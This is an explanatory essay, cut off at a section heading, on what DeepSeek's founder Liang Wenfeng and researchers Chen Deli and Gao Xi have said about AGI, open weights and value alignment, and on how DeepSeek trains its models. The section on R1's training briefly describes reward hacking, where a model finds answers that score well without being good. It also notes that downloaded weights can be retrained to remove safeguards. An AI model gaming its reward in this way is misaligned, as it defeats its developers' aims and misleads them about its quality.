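# What DeepSeek's leaders have said about AGI, open source and AI risk

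## DeepSeek, the people who speak for it, and what is on record

DeepSeek (深度求索) is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, and lets anyone download most of them. Its stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work a person can do. Its founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, seldom speaks in public, and the company has published little about whom its AI should serve. Most of what outsiders know of its leaders' views comes from six occasions between May 2023 and November 2026, when Liang and two of his staff talked about AGI, open source or the effects of AI on society.

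### From hedge fund to AI developer

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer (幻方), a hedge fund that Liang co-founded in 2015 and that trades using mathematical models instead of fund managers' judgement. By 2021 Liang was buying Nvidia chips in bulk for an AI project, and he reportedly had about 10,000 A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China. In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a new firm to work on AGI. The firm became a separate company, DeepSeek, that July, and High-Flyer was its only backer for almost three years.

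DeepSeek released its first models in November 2023. V2, in May 2024, set off a price war among Chinese developers. The model cost 1 yuan per million tokens (word fragments) to run, about a seventieth of the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, according to the introduction to Liang's July 2024 interview in *Deepseek*, an annotated English translation by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, made the company famous in January 2025, when its app went to the top of Apple's US download chart and Nvidia's share price fell by about a sixth in a day. The V4 series came out in 2026, with a preview in April and the final version of the largest model, V4-Pro, in August. The index of DeepSeek's release notes (DeepSeek, 2025) now runs from July 2024 to 13 November 2026, and all twenty entries announce a model, an app or a feature for developers.

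Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reported DeepSeek's first outside funding in June 2026. A second, larger round followed in October. *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, in The Information, put that round at nearly $16 billion. Guo 郭 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, put it at 105.5 billion yuan and the company's value at 615.5 billion yuan. The round's 31 backers included the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and several state-owned firms, including China Mobile and China Telecom. DeepSeek has also hired a securities firm to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market.

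These shareholders have almost no say in how Liang runs the company. In the second round they bought into a partnership that holds about 17% of DeepSeek and is managed by a company in which Liang owns 99%. They share in the profits but have no votes. The first round worked much the same way, except that the state's AI investment fund put in its roughly 980 million yuan separately. IT Home IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimated that Liang held 67.42% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, after both rounds. So no other investor can overrule Liang when he describes what DeepSeek is for, although regulators and the state have their own ways of doing so.

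In October 2026 an update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model became the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Around the end of that month the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, as Tao (2026) reported in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*.

### The three speakers

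Liang, born in 1985, comes from Guangdong province and studied electronic and communication engineering at Zhejiang University. Shen 沈 (2026), in *梁文锋和哈萨比斯两个为AGI下注的人*, described him as a programmer with no social media accounts who gives no public speeches. The last point is slightly overstated, since he gave a keynote on quantitative investment at an awards ceremony for private funds in August 2019. But he has mostly left public speaking about AI to others. According to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a Reuters article reprinted by Fidelity, he had given two media interviews by January 2025. Both were with Waves (暗涌), a business outlet owned by the Chinese publisher 36Kr. The earlier interview, available in English as 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), dates from two months before DeepSeek became a separate company.

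Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, gave a talk in March 2024 on value alignment, which means training a model so that its answers and actions fit chosen human values. In November 2025, Chen spoke at the World Internet Conference, a yearly event that the Chinese government organises in Wuzhen, Zhejiang province. A year later, Gao Xi, a research engineer, took part in a dialogue on AI at the conference's main forum.

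Liang has also attended two meetings with China's leaders. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, he was at a symposium where Premier Li Qiang asked experts and business people to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report. On 17 February he was among the heads of private companies who met President Xi Jinping in the Great Hall of the People. The Reuters article that Fidelity reprinted describes state television footage of the symposium, with a youthful Liang among grey-haired academics and officials, and The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025) ran a still of him with Xi. The invitations are good evidence of how highly the leadership rated DeepSeek at the time, but they don't show what Liang told it, and there is no published text of any length from him from either meeting.

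### AGI, open weights and alignment targets

Definitions of AGI vary. The Star used a common one, AI that "reaches or surpasses human cognitive capabilities". OpenAI's definition, which Reuters cited in its profile of Liang, is autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. A system might meet the first definition but not the second if it matched people on every test of reasoning but couldn't do a job for a month. DeepSeek names AGI as its goal without saying which definition it means, so readers have to infer the meaning from how each speaker uses the term.

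DeepSeek calls its models open source, though "open weights" is more exact. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines or train it further. DeepSeek publishes weights, technical papers and some of its code, but not its training data, so outsiders can use and alter its models but cannot rebuild them from scratch. Since R1, DeepSeek has released most of its models under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use.

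An alignment target specifies whose instructions, interests or values a developer intends its AI to serve, and within what limits. It differs from the company's mission, which is what the developer says it exists to achieve. Suppose an employer asks a model to write a notice that misleads staff about their pay. One developer might train its model to obey the paying customer, while another might train its model to refuse because the notice would harm the employees. Both developers could have "build AGI" as their mission, so the mission alone does not determine what the model should do.

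Open weights make the question harder because a developer loses much of its control over a model once it publishes the weights. A company that offers a model only through its own website can filter requests and block answers, but those filters don't come with downloaded weights. DeepSeek acknowledged this in a risk policy of December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company committed to testing models meant for open release without the safeguards of its own service. People who download a model can also change the behavior DeepSeek trained into it.

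### The mission statement

On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, DeepSeek describes itself as a Chinese company "dedicated to making AGI a reality". It adds, "Unravel the mystery of AGI with curiosity. Answer the essential question with long-termism", but does not explain on the page what the essential question is.

ChinaTalk correctly noted in 2024 that this mission statement, unlike earlier ones in the field, does not mention safety, competition or the stakes for humanity. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, commits the company to AGI that benefits all of humanity. DeepSeek's statement presents AGI as a scientific puzzle and does not say who should have it or benefit from it.

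Three sentences on a profile page are weak evidence that a company does not care about safety, just as a grander mission statement would be weak evidence that it does. Liang may not attach much importance to the wording. He told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek's vision had never been put in writing and lay in how its people worked, according to *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, a version of his remarks edited by Tencent's technology news service, 腾讯科技. If that is accurate, what he and his colleagues say is a better guide to the company's purpose than its slogan.

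### The statements and how far to trust them

| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Language | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Liang Wenfeng | Interview with Waves | Chinese; English translation | Published interview |
| March 2024 | Chen Deli | Talk on value alignment | Chinese | Public talk |
| July 2024 | Liang Wenfeng | Second interview with Waves | Chinese; English translation | Published interview |
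| November 2025 | Chen Deli | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | Chinese | Public talk, press reports |
| May 2026 | Liang Wenfeng | Closed meeting with investors | Chinese | Unconfirmed transcript |
| 3 November 2026 | Gao Xi | World Internet Conference, Wuzhen | Chinese; English press report | Public talk, press reports |

The two Waves interviews are the most reliable sources. An established outlet printed them at length, with the questions, and Liang went back to it a year after the first interview, which he probably would not have done if it had misquoted him badly. The interviews can be read closely, but the translations need some care. In the 2024 interview, Liang explains what a company gains by open-sourcing its work. ChinaTalk translates this gain as "cultural attraction" and Reuters as "soft power". The first sounds like a remark about recruiting engineers and the second like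 one about national influence, so English readers could draw quite different conclusions. The interviews are also old. In July 2024 Liang had no short-term plans to raise money, but two years later he had raised more than 150 billion yuan.

A public talk is hard to disown because an audience heard it, but readers who have only press reports of it get a journalist's selection. Gao's conference talk is an example. Zhang 张 (2026), in *高熙：人工智能的竞赛中，真正的对手是时间*, and Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026) both report Gao saying that the real opponent in AI is time and that nobody will care which company AGI comes from, so those two points are reliable. Each report also includes remarks that the other lacks, and these rest on a single source. The conference's theme that year was openness and open source, so a speaker on the main stage had good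 reason to emphasize it.

The transcript of the investor meeting is the longest of the six texts and the least well verified. It began to circulate in July 2026, and the business news site Huxiu published it as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026), with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. Two National Business Daily reporters checked it with an institution that had invested in DeepSeek, and the institution vouched for both the meeting and the content (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). This is enough to take the main lines of argument seriously, but not to base a conclusion on a single word or number.

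Remarks from unnamed insiders rank lower still, and the table omits them. In March 2025, for example, The Star quoted a person close to the company on Liang's priorities. That person may well have been right, but Liang did not make the remarks himself.

Documents that DeepSeek issues in its own name carry more authority than any employee's talk, but they can disappear. The company posted its risk policy on the evening of 3 December 2026, and the next day the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网) found the file gone (*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026).

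A speaker's position in the company matters as much as the reliability of the text. Liang controls DeepSeek, but nobody at the company has confirmed his fullest account of its plans. Gao's remarks are recent and public, but Gao is a research engineer, and neither report suggests that a research engineer decides what DeepSeek's models are for.

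## Liang Wenfeng's May 2023 interview: why a hedge fund set out to build AGI

Liang Wenfeng gave his first public interview to Waves, which published it on 23 May 2023, about six weeks after his hedge fund announced that it would build large AI models. He said the goal was AGI and the motive was curiosity, and that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for it. He hoped to share most of the results. Nobody asked him about the dangers of AI, and he didn't raise them.

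Yu Lili wrote the article, and Cosmia Nebula later translated it into English. The translation covers the whole conversation but mistranslates some passages, and some of these errors change what Liang appears to have promised.

### The fund and its chips

暗涌Waves dated High-Flyer's announcement to 11 April 2023, while *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks* (Xu, 2023) dated it to 14 April. According to Baptista of Reuters, the fund said it would devote itself to AI "that benefits all of humanity", set up an independent research group and "explore the essence of AGI". Liang did not repeat the phrase about benefiting humanity in the interview, and DeepSeek's mission statement has nothing like it.

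Rumours soon spread that High-Flyer would use the new models to trade stocks. Lu Zhengzhe, the fund's managing director, denied this on WeChat and wrote that AGI was far more useful and valuable than that. An unnamed source at the fund told Xu's news service, Yicai Global, that the research had nothing to do with finance and that the fund cared about "long-term social value".

High-Flyer was unusually well equipped for a newcomer. Its first computing cluster had 1,100 of Nvidia's A100 chips and cost 200 million yuan, Baptista reported. Its second, completed in 2021, had around 10,000 and cost 1 billion yuan. After the US export ban of September 2022, later entrants could not simply buy the same machines. 暗涌Waves, citing the business magazine Caijing Eleven, reported that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such processors at the time of the interview. The fund had also gathered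 nearly 100 AI engineers by the time DeepSeek launched, according to the business news site KrASIA.

Building a large model was expensive even for a rich fund. In the Chinese text, Waves put the cost of starting work on one at US$50 million, with more than US$10 million for each training run. Nebula's translation gives the same numbers in yuan, understating the costs by a factor of about seven.

People around Liang had not taken his chip purchases very seriously and saw them as a passion project, Fortune (2025) reported. One business partner recalled that Liang "couldn't articulate his vision", a remark Fortune quoted from the Financial Times. The interview was therefore the first time he explained at any length what the chips were for.

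Liang said that many of High-Flyer's core staff had worked on AI from the start, and had tried many fields before settling on finance, which was complex enough to be interesting. AGI was perhaps one of the next hardest things to do, he said, so for them the question was how to do it, not why. Liang had long thought that software could outdo people at skilled work. In an earlier speech on quantitative investing, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, he said that on the technical side of investing, programs "already far surpass most human capabilities".

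### Language, thought and AGI

When the interviewer asked why he described the project as research and exploration, Liang said that he wanted to test some conjectures, such as that language may be the essence of human intelligence and human thinking may be a process in language. He suggested that when people believe they are thinking, they may be "weaving language" in their heads. If so, human-like AI could arise from large language models.

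Liang put this tentatively. The Chinese word for "may" (可能) occurs four times in three sentences. *Behind China's rising AI startup DeepSeek* (Zhao, 2025), an article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that prints the Chinese beside the English, keeps all four. Nebula's version drops the third, so Liang seems to assert outright that people who think they are thinking are "actually weaving language". When the interviewer asked what excited him most about the work, he said it was finding out whether the conjecture was true.

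The passage also gives the best indication of what Liang meant by AGI in 2023. He spoke of "human-like artificial intelligence" (类人的人工智能) and put "AGI" after it as an equivalent. This standard is based on resemblance to human thought rather than on economic value, as OpenAI's is. Liang named no abilities that a system would need to qualify, and he gave no date.

Building a language model tests only part of the conjecture. If a model trained mainly on text came to reason as well as people do, that would confirm the practical half, that AGI can come from language models. It would not show that people think in language, because a machine might reach the same abilities in a different way. A failure would be just as hard to interpret, since the model might have been too small or badly trained. A company that wants to build AGI needs only the practical half to be true, and the great improvement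 in language models since 2023 supports that half.

Some Chinese researchers have rejected even that half. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), has argued that today's popular models are not truly intelligent because they depend on huge amounts of data and computing power. In an interview reproduced in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, he said human-like AI needs a framework that imitates the brain's top-down processes, in which the mind shapes what it perceives.

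Liang planned to start with language models and expected to add vision later. He said that language models were probably a necessary step towards AGI and already showed its first traits. A necessary step need not be sufficient, so they could have been a sensible place to start even if he was wrong about the nature of thought.

Liang's more modest near-term aim was to reproduce GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, and study the many mysteries he said it still held. He distinguished this research from copying, which a company could do cheaply with published papers and open-source code. Research required many experiments and comparisons, and so needed more chips and better people. He ruled out building products for particular industries and said the company would not rush into applications.

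### Curiosity and money

Liang said he bought the chips, like he started the new company, out of curiosity. High-Flyer had gone from one graphics card to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000, and he said people were mostly mistaken to look for a hidden business logic in this. He wanted to know the limits of AI's abilities. He traced the interest to AlexNet, an image-recognition program whose low error rate revived neural-network research in 2012, and said that OpenAI's GPT-3 had made the need for computing power clear in 2020.

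The account is slightly oversimplified. *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, a WIRED article, describes the fund's supercomputers as machines for analysing financial data. Liang told Waves that trading alone would have needed only a few cards and that High-Flyer had done a lot of research outside investing. But the example he gave was a search for a model that could describe the whole financial market. Real curiosity may have motivated that research, but a fund could also have made a great deal of money from such a model.

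The interviewer remarked that it was crazy for a commercial firm to take up research with no limit on spending. Liang replied that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for the new company if he had to, because basic research returned so little on what it cost. He said OpenAI's early investors had surely not been thinking about their returns either.

Liang's most quoted line compares buying the computing cluster to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play. Fortune kept that context, but Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, joined the line to his answer about the lack of a commercial reason, as if both came from a single reply about the cost of large models. The magazine's readers could easily take the piano to mean AGI itself. Zhao went further and described DeepSeek as more like a side project or hobby for Liang, a description Liang did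 not use in the interview.

Liang said High-Flyer could fund the work from its research budget and, if necessary, redirect some of the several hundred million yuan it gave to charity each year. He was also talking to outside investors, but many venture capital firms had doubts because they wanted products soon and a way to sell their stakes. High-Flyer was DeepSeek's only backer for the next three years. That could reflect Liang's choice to put research before profit, but it may also be because investors were slow to fund him on his terms.

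Liang had other reasons to stress curiosity. DeepSeek was still hiring, and he told Waves that he wanted people with passion and solid basic skills. Such people are more likely to join a company that promises them research. The interviewer also mentioned the suspicion that High-Flyer was talking about AI to promote its other business, and Liang answered that the fund had largely stopped raising outside money. These reasons don't show that his curiosity was false, and his willingness to spend heavily without a product is better evidence for it than anything he said. But curiosity explains why someone would want to build AGI, and we can learn little from it about what the finished system should do, or for whom.

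Liang argued that his team was then one of the most suitable candidates to try to build AGI because it wanted to and was able to. The same argument would have applied to any keen and well-funded group.

### Sharing most of the results

Liang argued for openness when asked about the business model. He said the company's current thinking was to share most of its training results publicly later, in a way that could be combined with making money. He hoped that more people, and "even a small app", could use large models cheaply, and that the technology would not be monopolized by some people and companies.

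Both versions make the point about monopoly, but Nebula's English translation is firmer than the Chinese. It omits "later on" (后边), so a plan for the future sounds like one for the present. It also refers to the technology being in the hands of "a few" people and companies, but the Chinese (一部分) means "some" or "a portion".

A larger difference comes in Liang's next answer, about what would set DeepSeek apart. He said that the big companies might tie their models to their own platforms, while DeepSeek's would be "completely free" (完全自由). Nebula translates this as "open", which a reader in 2026 will take to mean open weights. In context, Liang meant that customers would not be tied to anyone's platform. He used the Chinese term for "open source" only for other people's code and the programmers who contribute to it, never for DeepSeek's models.

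In May 2023, Liang described a provisional plan to publish most of what he called "training results". The phrase could cover model weights, papers or both, and "most" let the company choose what to hold back. This was a much weaker commitment than his July 2024 promise not to go closed-source.

His argument also supports something short of full openness. If the worry is that small developers will have to pay whatever a few large companies charge, a cheap online service would largely solve it, and the company running it could keep its weights private. Published weights also protect users if a company later raises its prices or shuts down its service, because it cannot take back the copies they have. Liang did not make this last point in 2023.

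The position also had a commercial side. Liang expected both large companies and start-ups to have built their own language models by the following year, because OpenAI had shown what direction to take and the methods were in published papers and code. He thought nobody could quickly gain a crushing technical lead. If he was right, secrecy would have protected little, and a newcomer without a platform had much to gain from low prices and wide use. The position therefore served both his commercial interest and his stated principle, and it is unclear from the interview which mattered more to him.

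Liang's concern about concentration was economic. He spoke of access and monopoly, but did not discuss what a government or company might do if it alone had AGI, or what harm people might do with a model that anyone could use.

### Safety, control and misuse

In the full Chinese text, neither the questions nor the answers touch on AI safety, control or misuse. The interviewer asked about competitors, funding, chips, recruitment and management. One question that might seem related, about whether the price of such an endless undertaking worried Liang, was about money, and he replied that innovation was expensive and sometimes wasteful. The "madness" in the article's title likewise refers to the spending and the devotion of the people involved.

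The interview could have covered AI risk. In a Chinese journal that November, 马 (2023), a philosopher of science at Xiamen University, noted that ChatGPT's popularity had revived worries about AI's future and its potential risks. But a business reporter might have thought this less urgent than asking why a hedge fund was building AGI.

Liang's silence on safety is weak evidence of indifference, because nobody asked him about it and a founder who cared could have given the same answers. Suppose a founder who cared would leave safety out of an interview like this 90% of the time, and an indifferent founder would always leave it out. A reader who began with even odds would then put the chance of indifference at about 53%. The 90% is a guess, but any plausible figure gives a small shift. Waves may also have cut parts of the conversation, as editors of long interviews usually do.

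Liang's silence about safety is more informative about his motives, because the interviewer asked about those several times. Someone who had founded an AI company mainly to make AGI safe would very probably have said so. It is fair to conclude that safety was not his main reason for starting DeepSeek, but this doesn't establish how much he cared about it.

Liang did speak about values when discussing his staff, saying that High-Flyer chose recruits who shared its values and relied on its culture to keep them in step. This culture was not written down, because he thought written rules got in the way of innovation, and managers taught it by example. He also explained that the fund set no performance targets, using its sales staff as an example. Nebula's translation says here that the fund has no "so-called 'missions'", which sounds like a refusal to say what the organisation is for, but the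 Chinese word (任务) means "tasks". Liang did not say what values he had in mind, or whether an AI system should learn them too.

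## Chen Deli's March 2024 talk: shared core values and values chosen by the user

In March 2024, ten months after Liang's first interview, the DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli gave an online talk titled "Harmony without Uniformity" (和而不同) at Nvidia's developer conference, GTC. He discussed which values an AI system should learn, a question Liang had not addressed. Chen proposed that a small core of values should hold for everyone and that users should choose the rest. This is the closest anyone at DeepSeek has come in public to describing an alignment target.

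### The standing of the talk

The title is a phrase from the *Analects* of Confucius, in which the gentleman seeks harmony without sameness. The subtitle names the method, "decoupling" the value alignment of large language models.

DeepSeek announced the talk on its WeChat account on 20 March 2024 as an invited lecture by High-Flyer AI and DeepSeek. On a personal website, Chen claims the role of "public spokesperson" at the event. The same page has the common disclaimer "All opinions are my own", which probably refers to the website. The talk therefore has more authority than a researcher's private view, but less than a policy, because it did not commit DeepSeek to training any model in this way.

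The source for this argument is an account by QbitAI (量子位), a Chinese technology outlet, published by 36Kr. It is not a transcript, so the outline of the argument is more reliable than the exact wording.

### One set of values for everyone

Chen started from the premise that developers fix a model's values in its weights. Everyone who uses the model then gets the same values, though people in a diverse society disagree about family, religion, politics and much else. A developer can train the model to favour one side in these disagreements or to avoid taking sides, but either choice will suit some users better than others.

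A test by the Fudan University philosopher Xu Yingjin (2025) illustrates the problem. In *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战*, Xu posed as an unmarried woman who had her own home, earned 20,000 yuan a month and was in no hurry to marry. Xu asked DeepSeek's model whether she should marry soon, as her parents wanted. The model advised her to put herself first and answered that her present way of living was right if she woke up each morning looking forward to life. Xu found this typical of Western liberalism and at odds with Confucian family values, since the answer left out any duty to raise children.

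This single conversation is weak evidence that the model favours liberal answers in general, because the persona had already made her own preference clear, which would have swayed many human advisers too. But it shows how an answer that sounds like neutral advice can take a side. Xu Yingjin attributed the answer to text from the Chinese internet, where much of the discussion of marriage reflects the views of middle-class women in cities. If that is right, a model can pick up contested values even when its developer never meant to teach them.

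Models also agree on a good deal. Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek a 40-item questionnaire psychologists use to measure people's values. All three gave high priority to benevolence (concern for the people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone else). This is mildly encouraging for anyone hoping to find shared core values, but two models that both endorse benevolence can still disagree about whether it means telling the woman to please her parents.

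### How the proposal would work

Chen proposed separating two kinds of values that ordinary alignment mixes together. The model would have to respect a uniform set of core values whatever the user wanted, and users could set other values themselves.

The marriage question is not Chen's example, but it shows what this would change. A user who had chosen Confucian family values might get advice that gave weight to her parents' hopes and suggested ways to meet a suitable partner. Another user who cared most about independence might get help explaining to her parents why she wanted to wait. The facts given to the model about income and home would be the same in both cases, and neither answer would be a mistake.

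Now suppose a father asks how to keep his adult daughter locked in the house until she agrees to marry. He may sincerely believe that his family's values justify it. A core that protected people from violence and imprisonment would require the model to refuse, whatever his settings. A core is largely meant to protect people like the daughter, who is not the user, because a model that followed only its user's values would have no reason to consider her.

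Many requests are harder to assign to either the core values or the user's choice. In another of Xu Yingjin's tests, DeepSeek's model continued a novel set at the end of the Han dynasty and made a vulnerable group look sinister to create suspense. It dropped the plot after a prompt pointed out the problem, while ChatGPT avoided the problem from the start. One developer might treat demeaning portrayals as a breach of the core values, while another might let the novelist decide. Similarly, whether a model should write the employer's misleading notice about pay depends on whether the core values include honesty towards third parties. Two companies could therefore both adopt Chen's scheme and still build models that behave very differently.

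Engineers could build the adjustable part in several ways. The simplest is to have the user describe their values in an instruction that the model reads before each conversation. This takes little work, but the model may follow the instruction unevenly, and its trained preferences may still affect its answers. Developers could instead train a separate version for each set of values, but this takes more work and they would have to decide which sets to offer. In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues used a version of the second approach and built a set of models with different value preferences. They argued that existing training methods are often unstable and inefficient when a model has to satisfy several conflicting values.

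Letting users choose a model's values could also do harm. Someone with extreme views might prefer a model that shares them, which would then repeat those views back patiently and articulately. Xu Yingjin cited research by Hunt Allcott and colleagues in which people who left Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections became less politically polarised. The evidence is indirect, since the research studied a social network rather than a chatbot, but it does give a reason to let users choose the priorities behind the advice they get without letting them choose the facts.

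### Who sets the core

The developer, a government or some process that consulted the public could write the core values that must hold for everyone, and each would probably produce a different list. Xie, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in the conference paper *Navigating AI Value Conflicts* that people's moral principles and expectations diverge so deeply that a universal standard is "arguably untenable", and proposes a "Harmony in Diversity" approach to conflicts between values. A very small core might survive this objection, since almost everyone rejects the imprisonment of the daughter, but fewer people agree as the list grows.

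Chinese law already sets some of the values that AI services must follow. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023, seven months before the talk. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. It prohibits content that incites subversion of state power or the splitting of the country, harms national security or damages the country's image. The ban also covers terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false and harmful information. Providers must take steps against discrimination when they choose training data and when they design and optimise their models, so they can't meet the whole requirement by filtering the finished service.

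These requirements come from the law, not from Chen. Both the law and Chen use the word "core", but that doesn't show that Chen had the official list in mind. DeepSeek could not offer the Chinese public a model whose core values didn't meet the legal requirements, and any values it let users in China choose would also have to stay within the law.

Some of those limits concern questions on which people elsewhere legitimately disagree. An essay in favour of Taiwanese independence expresses an ordinary political opinion in Taipei, but a regulator in Beijing would treat it as incitement to split the country. Under Chen's scheme, a developer thinking only about the diversity of its users would leave the question to them, but one complying with Article 4 would have to settle it in the shared core values. The second choice can seem natural in China. Xu Yingjin's list of ideas that every model should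 reject, for example, includes separatism and subversion alongside terrorism and xenophobia.

The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public, and they don't govern someone in Brazil who runs DeepSeek's weights on a private machine. DeepSeek could in principle train a narrow core of values into its weights and add the Chinese requirements only to its Chinese service. But if it trains the legal limits into the weights, people who run them outside China get those limits too.

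### What DeepSeek trains its models to do

DeepSeek's technical papers are a better guide to its practice than a talk. *DeepSeek LLM*, the paper on its first general models, came out in January 2024, two months before GTC, and Chen lists it among his selected publications. The company fine-tuned those models on about 1.5 million example conversations, 300,000 on safety and the rest on helpfulness.

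For testing, DeepSeek sorted unsafe content into five categories: discrimination and prejudice, infringement of other people's legal rights, trade secrets and intellectual property, illegal conduct, and other safety issues. The first covers discrimination by ethnicity, religious belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, the same eight grounds named in Article 4. The categories on legal rights and trade secrets also closely match its clauses, and so much overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. DeepSeek's working idea of safety at the time of the talk therefore drew heavily on Chinese law. None of the five categories is named after the core socialist values, though the last includes "other sensitive topics", which could cover political questions. The paper's scheme has no counterpart to Chen's second part, the values that users choose.

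R1's training was more elaborate. DeepSeek first taught the model to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewards for good answers. A program calculated these rewards by fixed rules. *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT* describes one reward for accuracy, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem, and another for putting the answer in the required format. Such rules are predictable, but they can't measure whether a reply to the unmarried woman is kind or wise. DeepSeek therefore added a second stage of reinforcement learning, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which was meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while refining its reasoning.

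In this stage, DeepSeek kept the rules for reasoning problems and, for general requests, added reward models, which are separate networks trained to score answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that a model in training may find answers that score well without being good, a failure called reward hacking, so DeepSeek left learned rewards out until the model could reason reliably.

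To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of answers and used its own V3 model to pick the better answer in each pair. The reward model learned to give the preferred answer a higher score. For the safety reward model, DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe according to guidelines it had set beforehand. The helpfulness score depended only on the final answer, while the safety score also depended on the reasoning that led to it. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching reward model scored the answers to it.

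The training method, called GRPO, then compares several answers to the same prompt. If answer *i* earns reward *rᵢ*, its advantage is

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose the model writes four replies to the woman's question. Two tell her to follow her own wishes and earn 0.8 each, and two stress her duty to her parents and earn 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation 0.2, so the first pair gets an advantage of +1 and the second −1. If this happens often enough, the model will give the first kind of advice to nearly everyone, including users who would have preferred the second. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one behind Chen's complaint about values fixed in parameters. In R1's case, V3's judgements decided which answers counted as helpful,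 so any leaning V3 had on such questions could have passed into the new model.

"Harmless" in R1 looks somewhat like Chen's shared core values, since DeepSeek set the guidelines and applied them to everyone. "Helpful" differs from his second part because it rewards answers that a general judge prefers, whereas Chen wanted answers that fit the particular user's values. The aim of making R1 helpful and harmless still has backing from the top of the company. The version published in September 2025, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, lists both Chen and Liang as authors.

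The V4 series changed the method again. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate expert models for fields such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions, with reward models suited to each field. It then trained a single model to imitate all of them. That model writes its own answers, and training reduces a quantity called the reverse KL divergence:

*D*(student ‖ teacher) = Σ *p*ₛ(*y*) log [*p*ₛ(*y*) / *p*ₜ(*y*)]

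Here *p*ₛ(*y*) and *p*ₜ(*y*) are the probabilities that the student and the expert give to an output *y*. The sum is large when the student gives high probability to outputs the expert would rarely produce, so training makes the student less likely to produce them.

The overview of this process mentions no expert in safety or values, and none of the report's section headings are about either. This is only weak evidence that DeepSeek's aims changed, because the report is mostly about handling very long texts efficiently, and safety training could be part of the work on following instructions.

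V4's method would suit Chen's idea quite well except for its last step. DeepSeek could train one expert on Confucian family values and another on liberal ones, give both the same core values, and let the user pick. But the last step merges the experts, so everyone gets the same weights. R1's process doesn't separate core values from chosen ones either.

### Choosing values by changing the weights

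DeepSeek's users can choose a model's values in a cruder way, by downloading the model and training it further. Xu Yingjin compared this to Zhou dynasty government, which left much to local lords, and ChatGPT to the centralised rule of the Qin. Local training lets a community fit a model to its values without asking DeepSeek, but it also lets people train away the safeguards.

This is a serious problem for core values that must always apply. The father who wants to lock up his daughter can't change the model on DeepSeek's website, but someone with the weights and modest technical skill could train a copy to help him. Chen's proposal would need a way to make the core values much harder to change than the values users choose.

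Xu Yingjin doubted that language models could manage the balance at all. Xu argued that a harmless preconception becomes a prejudice when someone clings to it despite clear counterexamples. A model would therefore have to revise its beliefs as a person does, and a list of forbidden content would not be enough. Xu based this argument partly on the models' poor memory, citing a report that ChatGPT could handle only about 4,000 characters at a time. V4 can take in a million tokens, which removes that obstacle, but a model that can read a long history of counterexamples may still fail to revise its beliefs.

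## Liang Wenfeng's July 2024 interview: AGI as the goal and a promise to stay open

Waves published its second interview with Liang on 17 July 2024, four months after Chen's talk. Liang said that AGI was DeepSeek's goal, that it would arrive within our lifetimes and that the company would not go closed-source. He defended openness with arguments about competition, staff, reputation and the needs of Chinese technology, but did not discuss safety.

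Yu Lili again asked the questions. The Chinese text by 暗涌 and the English versions by ChinaTalk and Nebula agree on the main points, though both translations sometimes make Liang sound more certain than he was.

### The price war

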